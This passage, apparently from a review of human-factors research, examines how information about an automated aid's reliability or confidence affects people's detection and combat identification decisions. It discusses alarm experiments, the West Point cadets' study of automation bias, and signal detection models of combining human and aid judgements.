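The gain was small because the software was more likely right than wrong at both levels, so the statements rarely gave a student reason to change a decision. Tatasciore and colleagues report that in the icing study, the system was right on 89 percent of trials when it displayed high confidence and 25 percent when it displayed low confidence. Some pilots did the opposite of low-confidence advice, which is a good strategy if the advice is wrong three times in four. If levels of 89 and 25 percent had appeared equally often in the vehicle task, the possible gain would have been about six percentage points by the same calculation.

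A small possible gain may not explain every null result. In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, Bartlett and McCarley (2017) had people judge whether an image contained more blue or more orange, with help from an aid that was 93 percent reliable. Displaying the strength of the aid's evidence as a number did not help people use the aid better. A follow-up, *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, tested percentages and likelihood ratios such as 39:1 and also found no benefit. *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, a Flinders University thesis that appears to cover the same research, adds that people performed far below the statistical ideal whether or not the advice was graded. If people give too little weight to a very reliable aid's simple answer, a more detailed answer may not help them much.

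Showing more levels of certainty may even worsen detection. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, asked graduate students to find weapons and blades in X-ray images of baggage. A simulated aid used either two messages, "Danger" and "Safe", or four, with "Warning" and "Possible safe" added for less certain cases. When the aid was 90 percent reliable, the students' sensitivity (d′) averaged 1.87 with four messages, which was significantly worse than with two and lower than the aid's own 2.56.

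In principle, four messages should never be worse than two, because a participant could treat "Warning" as "Danger" and "Possible safe" as "Safe" and have the same information as in the simpler version. Either the extra messages confused or distracted people, or the result was due to chance. Zhou had only 18 usable datasets, six at each level of reliability, and at 70 and 80 percent the two versions did not differ significantly. The students also had no second task, so the experiment can't show whether the graded messages would have helped them divide their attention.

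### Experiments that made people busier

Bustamante and Bliss (2005), in *Effects of Workload and Likelihood Information on Human Response to Alarm Signals*, varied workload and likelihood information. Thirty students did a tracking task and a resource-management task from a set designed to resemble cockpit work. A second monitor, at a right angle to the first, gave alarms about two simulated engines. For each alarm, the student could ignore it or turn aside and call up the engine readings.

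In one 30-minute session, all 100 alarms looked and sounded the same, and 18 were real. In the other, the system sorted the alarms into two kinds. A yellow "WARNING" with a low tone was real 5 percent of the time, and a red "DANGER" with a high tone was real 88 percent of the time. The researchers told the students these percentages in advance. During the first and last quarters of each session, the students had to track by hand and deal with pump failures. In between, an autopilot did the tracking and the pumps worked.

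With identical alarms, students responded to 56 percent of the real ones and 54 percent of the false ones, as one would expect if they could not tell them apart. With two kinds of alarm, they responded to 80 percent of the real ones and 27 percent of the false ones. The gain in responses to real alarms was significantly larger when the students were busy. Bustamante, in *A signal detection analysis of the effects of workload*, also reports that likelihood information improved sensitivity to real alarms and that the effect varied with workload.

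The scoring rules make it possible to compare the students with an ideal user. Ignoring a real alarm lost three points, but ignoring a false one gained a point. The highest-scoring policy was therefore to investigate every "DANGER" and ignore every "WARNING", which meant responding to 78 percent of real alarms and 2 percent of false ones. The students came very close to the ideal rate on real alarms. They also discounted "WARNING" alarms, but not quite enough, and still investigated at least a quarter of the false ones.

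These results are the best evidence that likelihood information remains useful to busy people and may help them most. They also fit the idea that information is useful when its levels call for different actions, as 5 percent and 88 percent do. But a red light and a shrill tone seem urgent whatever their predictive value, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of urgency and predictive value. Bustamante and Bliss cite earlier research suggesting that predictive value matters more.

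Manzey and colleagues studied how a heavier workload affects people who already know an alarm's predictive value. Their participants ran a simulated chemical plant in which an alarm indicated a faulty product. Between 10 and 90 percent of alarms were real, depending on the group. After some practice, everyone saw a table with the true numbers of correct alarms, false alarms and misses.

In the second of the four experiments, participants could check an alarm against the plant's readings, and they checked almost every one even when they knew that only one in ten was real. In the fourth, the researchers gave other participants an additional task. These participants ignored most alarms when 10 percent were real, and acted on most without checking when 70 percent were real. At 30 and 50 percent, where a check is most informative, they still checked more than half. They also checked fewer silences.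 When 98 percent of silences were correct, participants in the second experiment checked none of them. When 93 percent were correct, those participants checked about 40 percent, but participants with the additional task checked only about 9 percent.

Being busy therefore seems to have made people follow the predictive values more closely. Making each check slower, in the third experiment, had much less effect. But the experiments were separate and everybody saw the table, so the comparison does not show how much worse busy people would have done without the table.

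### Information not looked at and information not acted on

None of these experiments varied workload and also recorded whether people looked at the likelihood information. Bustamante and Bliss came closest, but they measured how students responded to alarms, not where the students looked. The likelihood information in their display was also hard to overlook, because the tone alone distinguished the two kinds of alarm. A percentage beside a target on a screen is much easier to miss. In the Michigan experiment the figure was always on the screen, but the second task was the same for everyone and the researchers did not track participants' eyes.

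Researchers can sometimes tell from behaviour, without an eye tracker, whether people read a display. Tatasciore and colleagues' students must have read the confidence statements, because they answered differently when the statements differed. Manzey and colleagues' participants had seen the table and had already estimated the numbers fairly well from practice, so those who kept checking alarms that were 90 percent false had enough information and chose to check anyway, probably because they disliked the risk of missing a real fault. A more prominent display would not have changed their behaviour, but an extra task apparently did. When people respond the same way at every likelihood level, however, researchers can't tell from their responses alone whether they overlooked the display or read it and disregarded it.

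*Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control* (2025) addressed the simpler problem of getting people to read the information at all. It compared two ways of displaying, on a digital map for commanders, how likely AiTR software's identifications were to be correct. One version printed the probability in a label, and the other showed a dot that users had to hover over to see it. The researchers ran a simulated battle on the map and paused it at decision points to test what users understood of the situation.

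Users understood the situation best with the labels, which also ensured that they read all the relevant probabilities, since they did not have to hover. The sample was small, and the researchers compared only these two designs. Pausing the battle also gave users a break that a busy commander would not get, and understanding the situation well does not guarantee a good decision.

Labels are probably the safer choice for an operator with a second task, because he has to find time to hover. The hover design has an advantage for experimenters, however, because software can log every hover and so identify the probabilities that the user never opened and could not have read. If researchers varied the workload and compared that log with the user's decisions, they could tell how often busy people fail to look at the probability and how often they look but disregard it.

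## Telling cadets and civilians how well tested their adviser is

Soldiers may never hear a reliability figure for their aid, but somebody can usually tell them whether it has finished testing. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared how 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and 702 young civilians responded to that kind of description. The cadets took advice more often from an adviser described as extensively tested, while the civilians hardly distinguished between advisers. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust is better calibrated, but the well-tested adviser in their experiment was no more accurate than the other.

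### Ten aircraft and a second answer

Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. They judged by the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. They practised on five aircraft with immediate feedback and no time limit, then identified ten more with 7 or 10 seconds for each. The last five were harder because one of the three features could be completely hidden.

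After each answer, a supposed teammate, either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, offered an identification, and the participant could keep the first answer or change it. Participants read either that the teammate had "undergone extensive testing and training" for these conditions or that it was "still undergoing testing and being trained". The researchers call these the high-confidence and low-confidence conditions, although the wording describes the teammate's history, not its confidence about the aircraft in view. In about one in nine trials, the teammate gave no advice and the first answer stood.

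The researchers randomised the type of adviser, the description and whether the advice was correct, so the tested and untested advisers were both right about half the time. With two possible answers, that is no better than chance. Participants had no obvious way to discover this, since the researchers mention feedback only for the practice aircraft.

The cadets took the survey in May 2025. All were in a compulsory international relations course, whose director emailed 529 cadets and offered a bonus worth 0.1 percent of the course's points. The civilians came from an identical experiment, conducted in 2022 on about 9,000 adults in nine countries and reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023). To match the cadets, the researchers kept only civilians aged 25 or younger who had attended university.

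### How often people changed their answers

The table shows the share of cases in which participants changed their first answer, as Kahn and colleagues report it.

| Adviser | Cadets | Matched civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Extensively tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Still being tested | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| AI algorithm | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| Human analyst | 6.1% | 11.1% |

Cadets switched nearly twice as often for the tested adviser, a significant difference (p < 0.001). Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made no significant difference in either group. The effect of the description was 3.6 percentage points larger among cadets than among civilians. If every trial is treated as independent, the 95 percent interval for that difference is about 1 to 6 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

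The same paper's descriptive tables give much higher switching rates, 14 percent for cadets and 23 percent for civilians. Kahn and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy, but it may come from the denominators. If they divided the switches for each kind of adviser by *all* the trials with advice, every rate in the table would be about half its true value, and the rates for the two kinds of adviser would add up to the overall rate. The civilians' rates do add up (11.7 + 11.4 = 23.1 percent). The cadets' rates add up to 13.1 percent, slightly below 14, so this explanation is likely but not certain.

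If it is right, cadets switched answers in about 17 percent of cases with the tested adviser and 9 percent with the untested one, while civilians switched in about 23 percent with either. The advice was correct at random, so it contradicted the first answer about half the time. Assuming that people switched only when the advice contradicted them, cadets switched after about a third of contradictions from the tested adviser and a fifth from the untested one, while civilians switched after nearly half from either.

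### The description mattered slightly in the full survey

Horowitz and Kahn found that the description did have a small effect among all 9,000 civilians. They were about 1.6 or 1.7 percentage points more likely to switch when the adviser was described as extensively tested, after adjusting for country, practice score and other differences. The effect was statistically clear because the analysis included about 80,000 pieces of advice.

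The young civilians may have responded in the same way. If their published rates are half the true ones, their difference was about 0.6 points, with an approximate interval from −1.5 to 2.7, which includes both no effect and the effect in the full survey. Kahn and colleagues describe this group as relatively insensitive to the description, but a sample of 702 was too small to distinguish slight sensitivity from none.

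The effect also varied with people's trust in AI. Those with above-average trust were substantially more likely to switch when the researchers described the algorithm as tested. The description mattered less to those with below-average trust, so a statement about testing may do little to persuade the people who most doubt the technology.

The effect of testing also depended on skill. Civilians who had identified all five practice aircraft correctly switched about 20 percent of the time for a tested algorithm and 16 percent for an untested one. Those with low practice scores switched at about the same rate for both.

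### Wrong advice followed and right advice rejected

Kahn and colleagues looked at the easier trials with an AI adviser, where participants could check all the features themselves, to see whether advice led people into mistakes. They counted switching to the AI's wrong answer as "automation bias", a form of misuse, and failing to follow its right answer as "algorithm aversion", a form of disuse.

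| | Cadets | Matched civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Trials in the analysis | 516 | 1,592 |
| Wrong advice followed | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Right advice counted as rejected | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

Cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as civilians (p < 0.001). The reported percentages for both groups are too low because the totals include trials on which the advice was right. A regression limited to trials with wrong advice gives rates of 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians.

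The gap between cadets and civilians is probably wider still among people whom the advice contradicted. Wrong advice contradicts only people whose first answer was right, and cadets were right more often, scoring 77 percent during practice to the civilians' 52 percent. If both groups did about as well on the easier trials as in practice, wrong advice contradicted cadets about 200 times and civilians about 410 times. Cadets would then have given up roughly 10 percent of their correct answers when wrong advice contradicted them, compared with 35 percent for civilians.

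The figures for rejecting correct advice are much less informative. Kahn and colleagues write that they included only trials on which the advice contradicted the first answer. But the totals in the table are about what one would expect for *all* the easier trials with an AI adviser, and the advice would contradict the first answer on only half of those. People who were right the first time and then heard the AI agree seem to have counted as rejecting its advice, because they did not switch.

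At 77 percent accuracy, cadets would have disagreed with right advice only about 60 times, so they must have agreed with it in at least 170 of their 229 "rejections". By the same reasoning, civilians agreed with it in at least 330 of their 718. The similar percentages therefore do not show that the two groups were equally averse to good advice. They also do not support the conclusion by Kahn and colleagues that people reject right advice more readily than they accept wrong advice. Aversion may nevertheless be common in armed forces, as the Israeli experiments reported by Schneier suggest.

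Kahn and colleagues call their results the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, although Kogler had looked for misuse among soldiers in live fire two decades earlier. They do not break down the 20 mistakes by how the algorithm was described, so it is unknown whether cadets followed more wrong advice when it came from the "tested" algorithm. They also do not report how many of the mistakes were friendly aircraft that people came to call enemies, the only kind that could lead to friendly fire, and how many were enemy aircraft that they came to call friends.

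### The case for calling cadets better calibrated

The cadets' answers to other questions also suggest that they were informed, discriminating users. They scored nearly twice as high as the civilians on a short quiz about AI. More of them saw many beneficial uses for it (87.7 percent against 72.5), but they were also more worried about its dangers. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is on balance more accurate than humans, by 6.9 percentage points, while more civilians agreed than disagreed, by 26.6 points.

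Kahn and colleagues connect this with the earlier survey, in which switching rose and then fell as people's background in AI increased. The predicted switching rate with an AI adviser was 20 percent for people with the least background, 25 percent at the peak and 16 percent for those with the most. The cadets' average background score, 0.41, is well above the moderate scores at which switching peaked. West Point also teaches cadets to aim for "justified confidence", meaning that their expectations of a system should match its real accuracy. Someone with that aim would care how much an adviser had been tested, not whether it was a machine.

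Some evidence suggests that serving personnel think this way too. According to Brookings' *Trust but verify* (2024), service members' trust in partnering with AI depends on the machines' technical specifications, their perceived effectiveness and regulatory oversight. That evidence is about attitudes, while the West Point experiment has the advantage of recording what people did.

### A response to words, with no accuracy behind them

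The tested adviser was no more likely to be right than the other, so the cadets' extra reliance on it reflected its description rather than its accuracy. An ideal user who knew how the researchers generated the advice would have ignored both advisers.

If a cadet was right 77 percent of the time, changing an answer after the adviser disagreed would replace a right answer with a wrong one about three times in four. Describing the adviser as "extensively tested" made cadets change their answers more often in these cases, which should have lowered their accuracy on average unless they could sense which of their first answers were doubtful.

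The cadets had good reason to assume that a tested adviser would be more accurate, and outside the experiment it usually would be. Random assignment was also a sound way to isolate the effect of the description. But to learn whether people respond by the right amount, the researchers would have needed advisers that differed in accuracy, for example with the tested one right on 90 percent of trials and the other on 70 percent.

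Even then, the wording would have left participants to guess how large the difference was. "Extensive testing" describes how much an adviser has been tested, not how well it performed. A system could be only 60 percent accurate after years of trials, while one still in testing might already be 90 percent accurate. Stating reliability as a number at least shows users how large a difference they are responding to.

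The cadets saw only a sentence about the adviser's past, although Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) describes them as looking at "the tool's own confidence indicators". Reading the adviser's confidence about each target would be a more useful skill.

### Skill could produce the same difference

The two groups differed greatly in how well they did the task, and this alone could make one group heed the description and the other disregard it. Suppose a person's first answers are right with probability *a*, an adviser is right with probability *r*, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and the odds that it is the adviser are

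[*r* / (1 − *r*)] × [(1 − *a*) / *a*]

When the two disagree, the person should switch to the adviser's answer if the adviser is more likely than not to be right, which is the case whenever the adviser is more accurate than he is. The table shows the probability that the adviser is right for two levels of accuracy that a participant might reasonably have imagined.

| Person's first answers | Untested adviser, right 70% of the time | Tested adviser, right 90% of the time |
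|---|---|---|
| Right 52% of the time | 68% | 89% |
| Right 77% of the time | 41% | 73% |

A person with the civilians' average accuracy should accept both advisers' corrections, so the description should not affect their decision. A person with the cadets' accuracy should accept only the tested adviser's corrections. Two ideal users with the same understanding of AI would therefore respond differently to the description, and the one who ignored it would be just as well calibrated as the other.

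The real civilians were not ideal users, since they changed their answer only about half the time when the adviser contradicted them. They may not have been trying very hard. They scored 52 percent, which is close to guessing in a task with two answers, despite having unlimited time and feedback after every aircraft. People who had misunderstood the task, or were clicking through it, might not have read the sentence about testing.

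Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores in their regression, and cadets' odds of following wrong advice were still about 0.39 times those of civilians (95 percent interval, 0.19 to 0.81). But the practice test had only five aircraft, and luck alone would account for roughly three-quarters of the variance in the civilians' scores, so adjusting for the scores removes only part of any difference in skill. The regression also concerns wrong advice and does not test whether cadets and civilians of equal skill would respond differently to the description.

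The full survey allows a rough comparison with civilians. The most skilled of them, who had no West Point education, switched 20 percent of the time when the algorithm was tested and 16 percent when it was untested. If the corrected rates above are right, the cadets' difference was larger, at about 17 and 9 percent, although those figures combine human and AI advisers. Skill may therefore explain only part of the cadets' sensitivity to testing.

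### Three years and a military education

The civilians answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. Kahn and colleagues argue that the three-year gap does not matter much, because identifying aircraft from pictures requires no knowledge of technology and the average person still knows little about AI. But they acknowledge that greater exposure to AI tools since 2022 "undoubtedly" explains some of the cadets' stronger background. ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022, and by 2025 students anywhere could have learned from experience that a fluent answer may be wrong. Young civilians surveyed in 2025 might also have been warier of untested advice.

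General attitudes to AI could also have contributed. In an experiment described in *Bias in the Loop* (2025), 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggestions while extracting greenhouse gas figures from company reports. Attitudes to AI were the strongest predictor of their performance, and sceptics caught more of the AI's errors. The cadets were less convinced than the civilians that AI is more accurate than people, but they scored slightly higher on the overall trust scale (0.61 against 0.59), and that scale did not predict who followed wrong advice. Scepticism is therefore a weaker rival explanation than skill.

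The remaining differences are harder to adjust for. The cadets all attended one American academy and were answering a request from their course director, while the civilians lived in nine countries. Men made up 72 percent of the cadets and 43 percent of the civilians. Any of these differences might affect how carefully people read a sentence on a screen.

Training is the most practically important explanation, but the experiment gives the least direct evidence about it. West Point teaches all its cadets about responsible use of AI, and its theme for the 2024–25 academic year was the relationship between humans and machines in war. The sample therefore included no cadets without that education. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, had already argued from accidents involving Tesla cars, airliners and air defence systems that training can reduce automation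 bias. The comparison with civilians is consistent with that view, but Horowitz and his co-authors say they cannot prove it.

Horowitz told Defense One that the results suggest such training "could be effective", but that the cadets' preparation is probably not representative of the average military at present. Testing cadets before and after a course on AI, with advisers whose accuracy matched their descriptions, would show whether the course improved the cadets' calibration. Enlisted soldiers would be a better group to start with, since they are more likely to use a rifle-mounted aid and have not had four years at West Point.

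## Why knowing reliability shifts the decision to shoot more than it raises accuracy

Information about an aid's reliability has often changed people's decisions without making them noticeably more accurate. In the Toronto disclosure experiment, informed participants set a more appropriate criterion. The West Point cadets changed more answers for the adviser described as tested. But the mine hunters who knew the false alarm rate were no better at finding mines. This pattern arises largely because a person who weighs an aid's advice badly still gets most of the benefit of combining two imperfect opinions.

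### Two rules for combining opinions

In a simple example, an aid labels every figure "enemy" or "friend" and is right about 80 percent of enemies and 80 percent of friends. Half of the figures are enemies, mistaking a friend for an enemy is as bad as the reverse, and the soldier's errors are independent of the aid's. Without the aid, a soldier with a d′ of 1.5 is right 77 percent of the time.

If the aid gives only a label, the soldier should shift his cutoff for shooting. After "enemy", the odds are four to one that the figure is an enemy, so he should move the cutoff ln 4 / 1.5 = 0.92 standard deviations toward the friendly side. Out of 50 figures labelled "enemy", he then shoots 38 of the 40 enemies and 6 of the 10 friends. After "friend", he moves the cutoff equally far the other way, and his error rates for friends and enemies are reversed. Overall he is right 85 percent of the time.

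*Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, an online supplement to a 2025 paper on aided detection, sets out these steps for any yes-or-no aid. It also gives an approximation for the best combined sensitivity:

d′ ≈ √(d′₁² + d′₂² − 0.3 d′₁d′₂)

An aid that is right 80 percent of the time has a d′ of 1.68, so the formula gives 2.08, which also corresponds to 85 percent.

If the aid shows how strong its evidence is, the soldier can add that evidence to his own. He measures each impression from its midpoint in standard deviations, multiplies it by the d′ of its source, and adds the two results. The total is the logarithm of the odds that the figure is an enemy. Suppose a figure looks half a standard deviation friendlier than the midpoint, which contributes −0.75. A strong reading of 1 from the aid contributes +1.68, making the odds about five to two that the figure is an enemy. A weak reading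 of 0.2 contributes only +0.34, so the figure is probably a friend. A label-only aid would label the figure an enemy in both cases, and the soldier would shoot both times.

The combined sensitivity under this rule is √(1.5² + 1.68²) = 2.25, so the soldier is right 87 percent of the time. (The manuscript of Bartlett and McCarley omits the squares from this formula, but their predictions include them.)

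### Why a wrong belief costs so little

The table covers a soldier who misjudges the reliability of an aid that gives only labels. It shows how far apart he sets his two cutoffs and how often he is right.

| What he believes about the 80% aid | Distance between his cutoffs | Decisions that are right |
|---|---|---|
| It is worthless | 0 | 77% |
| It is right 67% of the time | 0.92 | 83% |
| It is right 80% of the time | 1.85 | 85% |
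| It is right 90% of the time | 2.93 | 84% |
| It is always right | No limit | 80% |

Correcting a shooter's belief about the aid's reliability from 67 percent to the true 80 percent doubles the distance between his cutoffs but adds less than two percentage points to his accuracy. Among 50 figures labelled "enemy", he shoots 2.6 more enemies on average, but also 1.8 more friends. A figure at the best cutoff is equally likely to be a friend or an enemy, so moving the cutoff slightly mostly replaces one kind of mistake with the other.

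The second row also describes someone who knows the aid's true reliability but shifts only half as far as he should, because he shoots the same way as someone who believes the aid is 67 percent reliable. Shooting decisions alone therefore can't show whether participants failed to learn the disclosed reliability or failed to apply it, so researchers have to ask them how reliable they think the aid is.

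### What small experiments can detect

Correcting the belief raises accuracy by about 0.13 in d′. Detecting that gain would take a larger experiment than Bartlett and McCarley's colour-judging experiments, in which each participant made 100 judgements with the aid and 100 without it. When the researchers compared the improvement in d′ between two groups of 36, the 95 percent interval extended about 0.34 either side of the estimate, more than twice the gain.

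If participants in a combat identification experiment varied as much, researchers comparing two groups of 12 would detect this gain only about 7 percent of the time, and with two groups of 18, about 8 percent. They would need nearly 500 people per group to detect it 80 percent of the time. With two groups of 12, they would probably miss even the difference between using the aid perfectly and ignoring it.

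The shift in criterion is much easier to detect. The distance between each participant's two cutoffs had a standard deviation of about 0.7 in the same research, and the corrected belief changes that distance by 0.92. An experiment with two groups of 12 would detect the change nearly nine times in ten. The criterion also has half the sampling error of d′, because it is half the sum of two z-scores with the sign reversed, while d′ is their difference.

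The model therefore predicts a result like the one from Toronto, where a change in reliance was detectable among 24 people, even if the information also improved accuracy by too little to detect. A gain of one or two percentage points would also have gone undetected among the soldiers shown a changing threat estimate.

### Unequal costs

Friendly fire can differ greatly even when total errors are similar. The next table uses the same aid and soldier but counts shooting a friend as five times as bad as sparing an enemy. In each of the first four rows, he uses the best cutoffs given that weighting and his belief about the aid.

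| What he believes about the 80% aid | Enemies spared, per 100 figures | Friends shot, per 100 figures | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is worthless | 31 | 1.7 | 40 |
| It is right 67% of the time | 26 | 1.3 | 32 |
| It is right 80% of the time | 20 | 2.0 | 30 |
| It is right 90% of the time | 15 | 3.6 | 33 |
| It is always right | 10 | 10 | 60 |

A soldier who believes the aid is right 90 percent of the time shoots almost twice as many friends as one who knows its true reliability, although his total penalty is only about a tenth higher. Obeying every label is now far worse than having no aid, whereas it was slightly better when both kinds of mistake counted equally. The percentage of correct decisions is also misleading here. The soldier who knows the true reliability makes 22 mistakes per 100 figures, compared with 15 when both kinds count equally, because he deliberately spares enemies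 to avoid shooting friends.

### Correlated errors

The example also assumes that the soldier and the aid make unrelated mistakes. If smoke or a borrowed uniform misleads both of them, the aid adds less. When the aid reports the strength of its evidence and its errors have a correlation of ρ with the soldier's, the best combined sensitivity is

d′ = √[(d′₁² + d′₂² − 2ρd′₁d′₂) / (1 − ρ²)]

A correlation of 0.5 lowers combined sensitivity from 2.25 to 1.85 and accuracy from 87 to 82 percent. At 0.89, the soldier adds nothing to what the aid provides.

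Correlated errors also reduce the weight that the weaker judge should receive relative to the stronger one. In this example the aid is slightly the better judge, so the soldier should favour it more than if the errors were independent, but be less certain of the combined answer. An experimenter who assumes independence could therefore misclassify a participant's reliance on the aid. This risk is smaller in laboratory tasks where a computer generates the aid's errors separately from the images.

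### How people compare with the ideal

Bartlett and McCarley ran three experiments, each with 36 people after exclusions. Participants were told that the aid was right 93 percent of the time, and they learned after every trial whether their own answer was right. They were right about 84 or 85 percent of the time alone and 90 or 91 percent with the aid, so they would have done better by always following the aid. Ideal use of its yes-or-no answer would have raised their aided sensitivity (d′) by 0.69, and ideal use of its graded evidence would have raised it by 1.00.

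The researchers compared participants' results with those expected from seven strategies. Participants did better than if they had settled each disagreement with the aid by tossing a coin, but worse than if they had always deferred to whichever was more accurate, themselves or the aid. Probability matching, which here means following the aid on a random 93 percent of trials, predicted their sensitivity fairly well and better than the other strategies did. But it doesn't describe how they made their decisions, because people using it would have agreed with the aid much more consistently.

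Two more flexible accounts fitted the choices about equally well. In one, participants shifted their cutoffs in the right direction but not far enough. Their cutoffs averaged 0.54 and 0.60 from the midpoint, while the best distance was 1.19. In the other, each person gave in to the aid in a fixed share of disagreements, anywhere from none to all. Bartlett and McCarley prefer the first account because it attributes a consistent habit to everyone. They suggest testing participants on images of different clarity. People who shift a cutoff should override the aid mainly when their own evidence is strong, while people who give in at random should override it equally often whatever they see.

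If the first account is right, people can know an aid's reliability and still make only about half the adjustment it warrants. Adjusting only halfway also loses more accuracy when the aid is very good. For someone with a d′ of 2 and an aid that is 93 percent reliable, the full adjustment gives about 95 percent accuracy and half the adjustment gives about 93 percent, or about a third more errors.

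Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, measured cutoffs and sensitivity together. Sixty students judged whether each rectangle came from a mostly short set, representing intact factory products, or a mostly long set, representing defective ones. The researchers made the task easy or hard and gave each student a weak aid and a strong one. Students did not know the aids' accuracy beforehand, but they got feedback and a practice block of 50 trials with each aid.

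| Student's d′ | Aid's d′ | Distance between cutoffs: best / actual | Aided d′: best / actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.6 / 1.2 | 1.3 / 1.1 |
| 1.0 | 2.3 | 3.9 / 2.0 | 2.3 / 2.0 |
| 2.3 | 1.0 | 0.7 / 0.7 | 2.3 / 2.1 |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 1.7 / 1.1 | 3.0 / 2.6 |

Students who found the task hard and had the strong aid separated their cutoffs only half as much as they should have, but their sensitivity was only about 13 percent below the best possible. The worked example shows the same pattern. Douer and Meyer attribute the small shift to these students overrating their own ability. The third row fits this pattern less well, because the average shift was right but sensitivity still fell short. Some students may have shifted too far and others too little, or students may have moved their cutoffs from trial to trial.

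Later experiments found that people fell furthest short of ideal use of an aid when it could help them most. Bartlett and McCarley's *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* compared aids that were right 60, 85 and 96 percent of the time. Only the 85 and 96 percent aids improved performance. Even with perfect use of the 60 percent aid, a person with a d′ of 1.5 would improve by less than one percentage point. *Leaving money on the table* (Munoz Gomez Andrade, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) varied the aid's reliability and the task's difficulty in an experiment with 127 participants. Aided performance was furthest from the ideal when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest.

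None of these tasks involved shooting, and the participants were not soldiers under orders. However, the shortfall does not seem limited to tasks with coloured dots, since *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* also found that people used an aid suboptimally. Bartlett and McCarley (2019) found in *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence in an Aided Signal Detection Task* that stating the aid's confidence in words, with or without a graphic, worked no better than giving it in numbers.

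### Uncertain cues without an aid

Bryant and Smith (2009), in *Impact of Uncertain Cues on Combat Identification Judgments*, tested whether uncertainty about a target's appearance also moves the criterion. Participants in the IMMERSIVE simulator watched 10 friends and 10 enemies in each of ten blocks and shot those they took for enemies. The two sides differed in uniform, rifle, direction of movement and whether they paused. In eight blocks, two figures from one side had a single feature of the other; for example, an enemy might wear a Canadian uniform.

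The researchers recruited 30 people but, judging by the statistics, analysed 24. Response bias differed significantly between blocks, but sensitivity did not. Bryant and Smith conclude that participants changed how much evidence they required but stayed equally good at telling friend from foe.

The paper describes the shift in the wrong direction. It interprets a positive bias score as readiness to shoot, but under its formula a positive score means reluctance, and the hit rates are consistent with the formula. Participants were therefore more reluctant to shoot in most blocks where some enemies resembled friends, and more ready to shoot in most blocks where some friends resembled enemies.

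Part of this could have happened without a change of criterion. If participants spared some of the enemies in friendly uniform, the hit rate would fall and the bias score would suggest general caution, even if they treated every other figure as before. That cannot explain why the hit rate was highest when two friends walked toward the participant, since every enemy in that block looked and behaved normally. The hit rate was among the lowest when two friends broke the usual pattern of pausing, and the researchers could not explain why. Everyone also completed the blocks in the same order, so practice or fatigue may have contributed.

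The evidence that sensitivity stayed the same is even weaker. Each block had only 10 friends and 10 enemies, so chance alone gives the difference in d′ between two blocks a margin of error of about 0.4. The test results printed in the paper for sensitivity are also identical to those for false alarms, probably because of a copying error. The experiment is compatible with a shift in criterion at constant sensitivity, but also with a modest loss of sensitivity.

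### The mesh display as an exception

Participants' higher sensitivity with the mesh than with the pie is harder to reconcile with the model. Better use of a reliability figure can raise d′ when researchers score all targets together. In the worked example, d′ rises from 1.93 for the soldier who believes the figure is 67 percent to 2.06 for the one who knows the true figure. But an experiment with 24 to 36 people would rarely detect a gain that small.

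Bartlett and McCarley tested 36 people under both conditions, and their margins of error for differences in d′ were still 0.2 to 0.3. An effect of 0.25 is therefore about the smallest that such an experiment could reliably detect as significant. For better cutoffs alone to produce that effect with an 80 percent reliable aid, mesh users would have to shift their cutoffs perfectly while pie users shifted theirs only about a third as far as they should. That difference should have been obvious in the response bias scores, but the reported improvement in reliance came from the integrated formats, not the mesh.

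Unless chance exaggerated the mesh's advantage, the remaining explanations are that participants saw the target more clearly or kept their cutoffs steadier. Researchers repeating the experiment could first score the "unknown" targets separately, which would rule out better use of the aid's "friend" reports as an explanation. If the true advantage is 0.25 and people vary as they did in the colour task, the experiment would need about 75 participants, each using both graphics, to have an 80% chance of detecting it.
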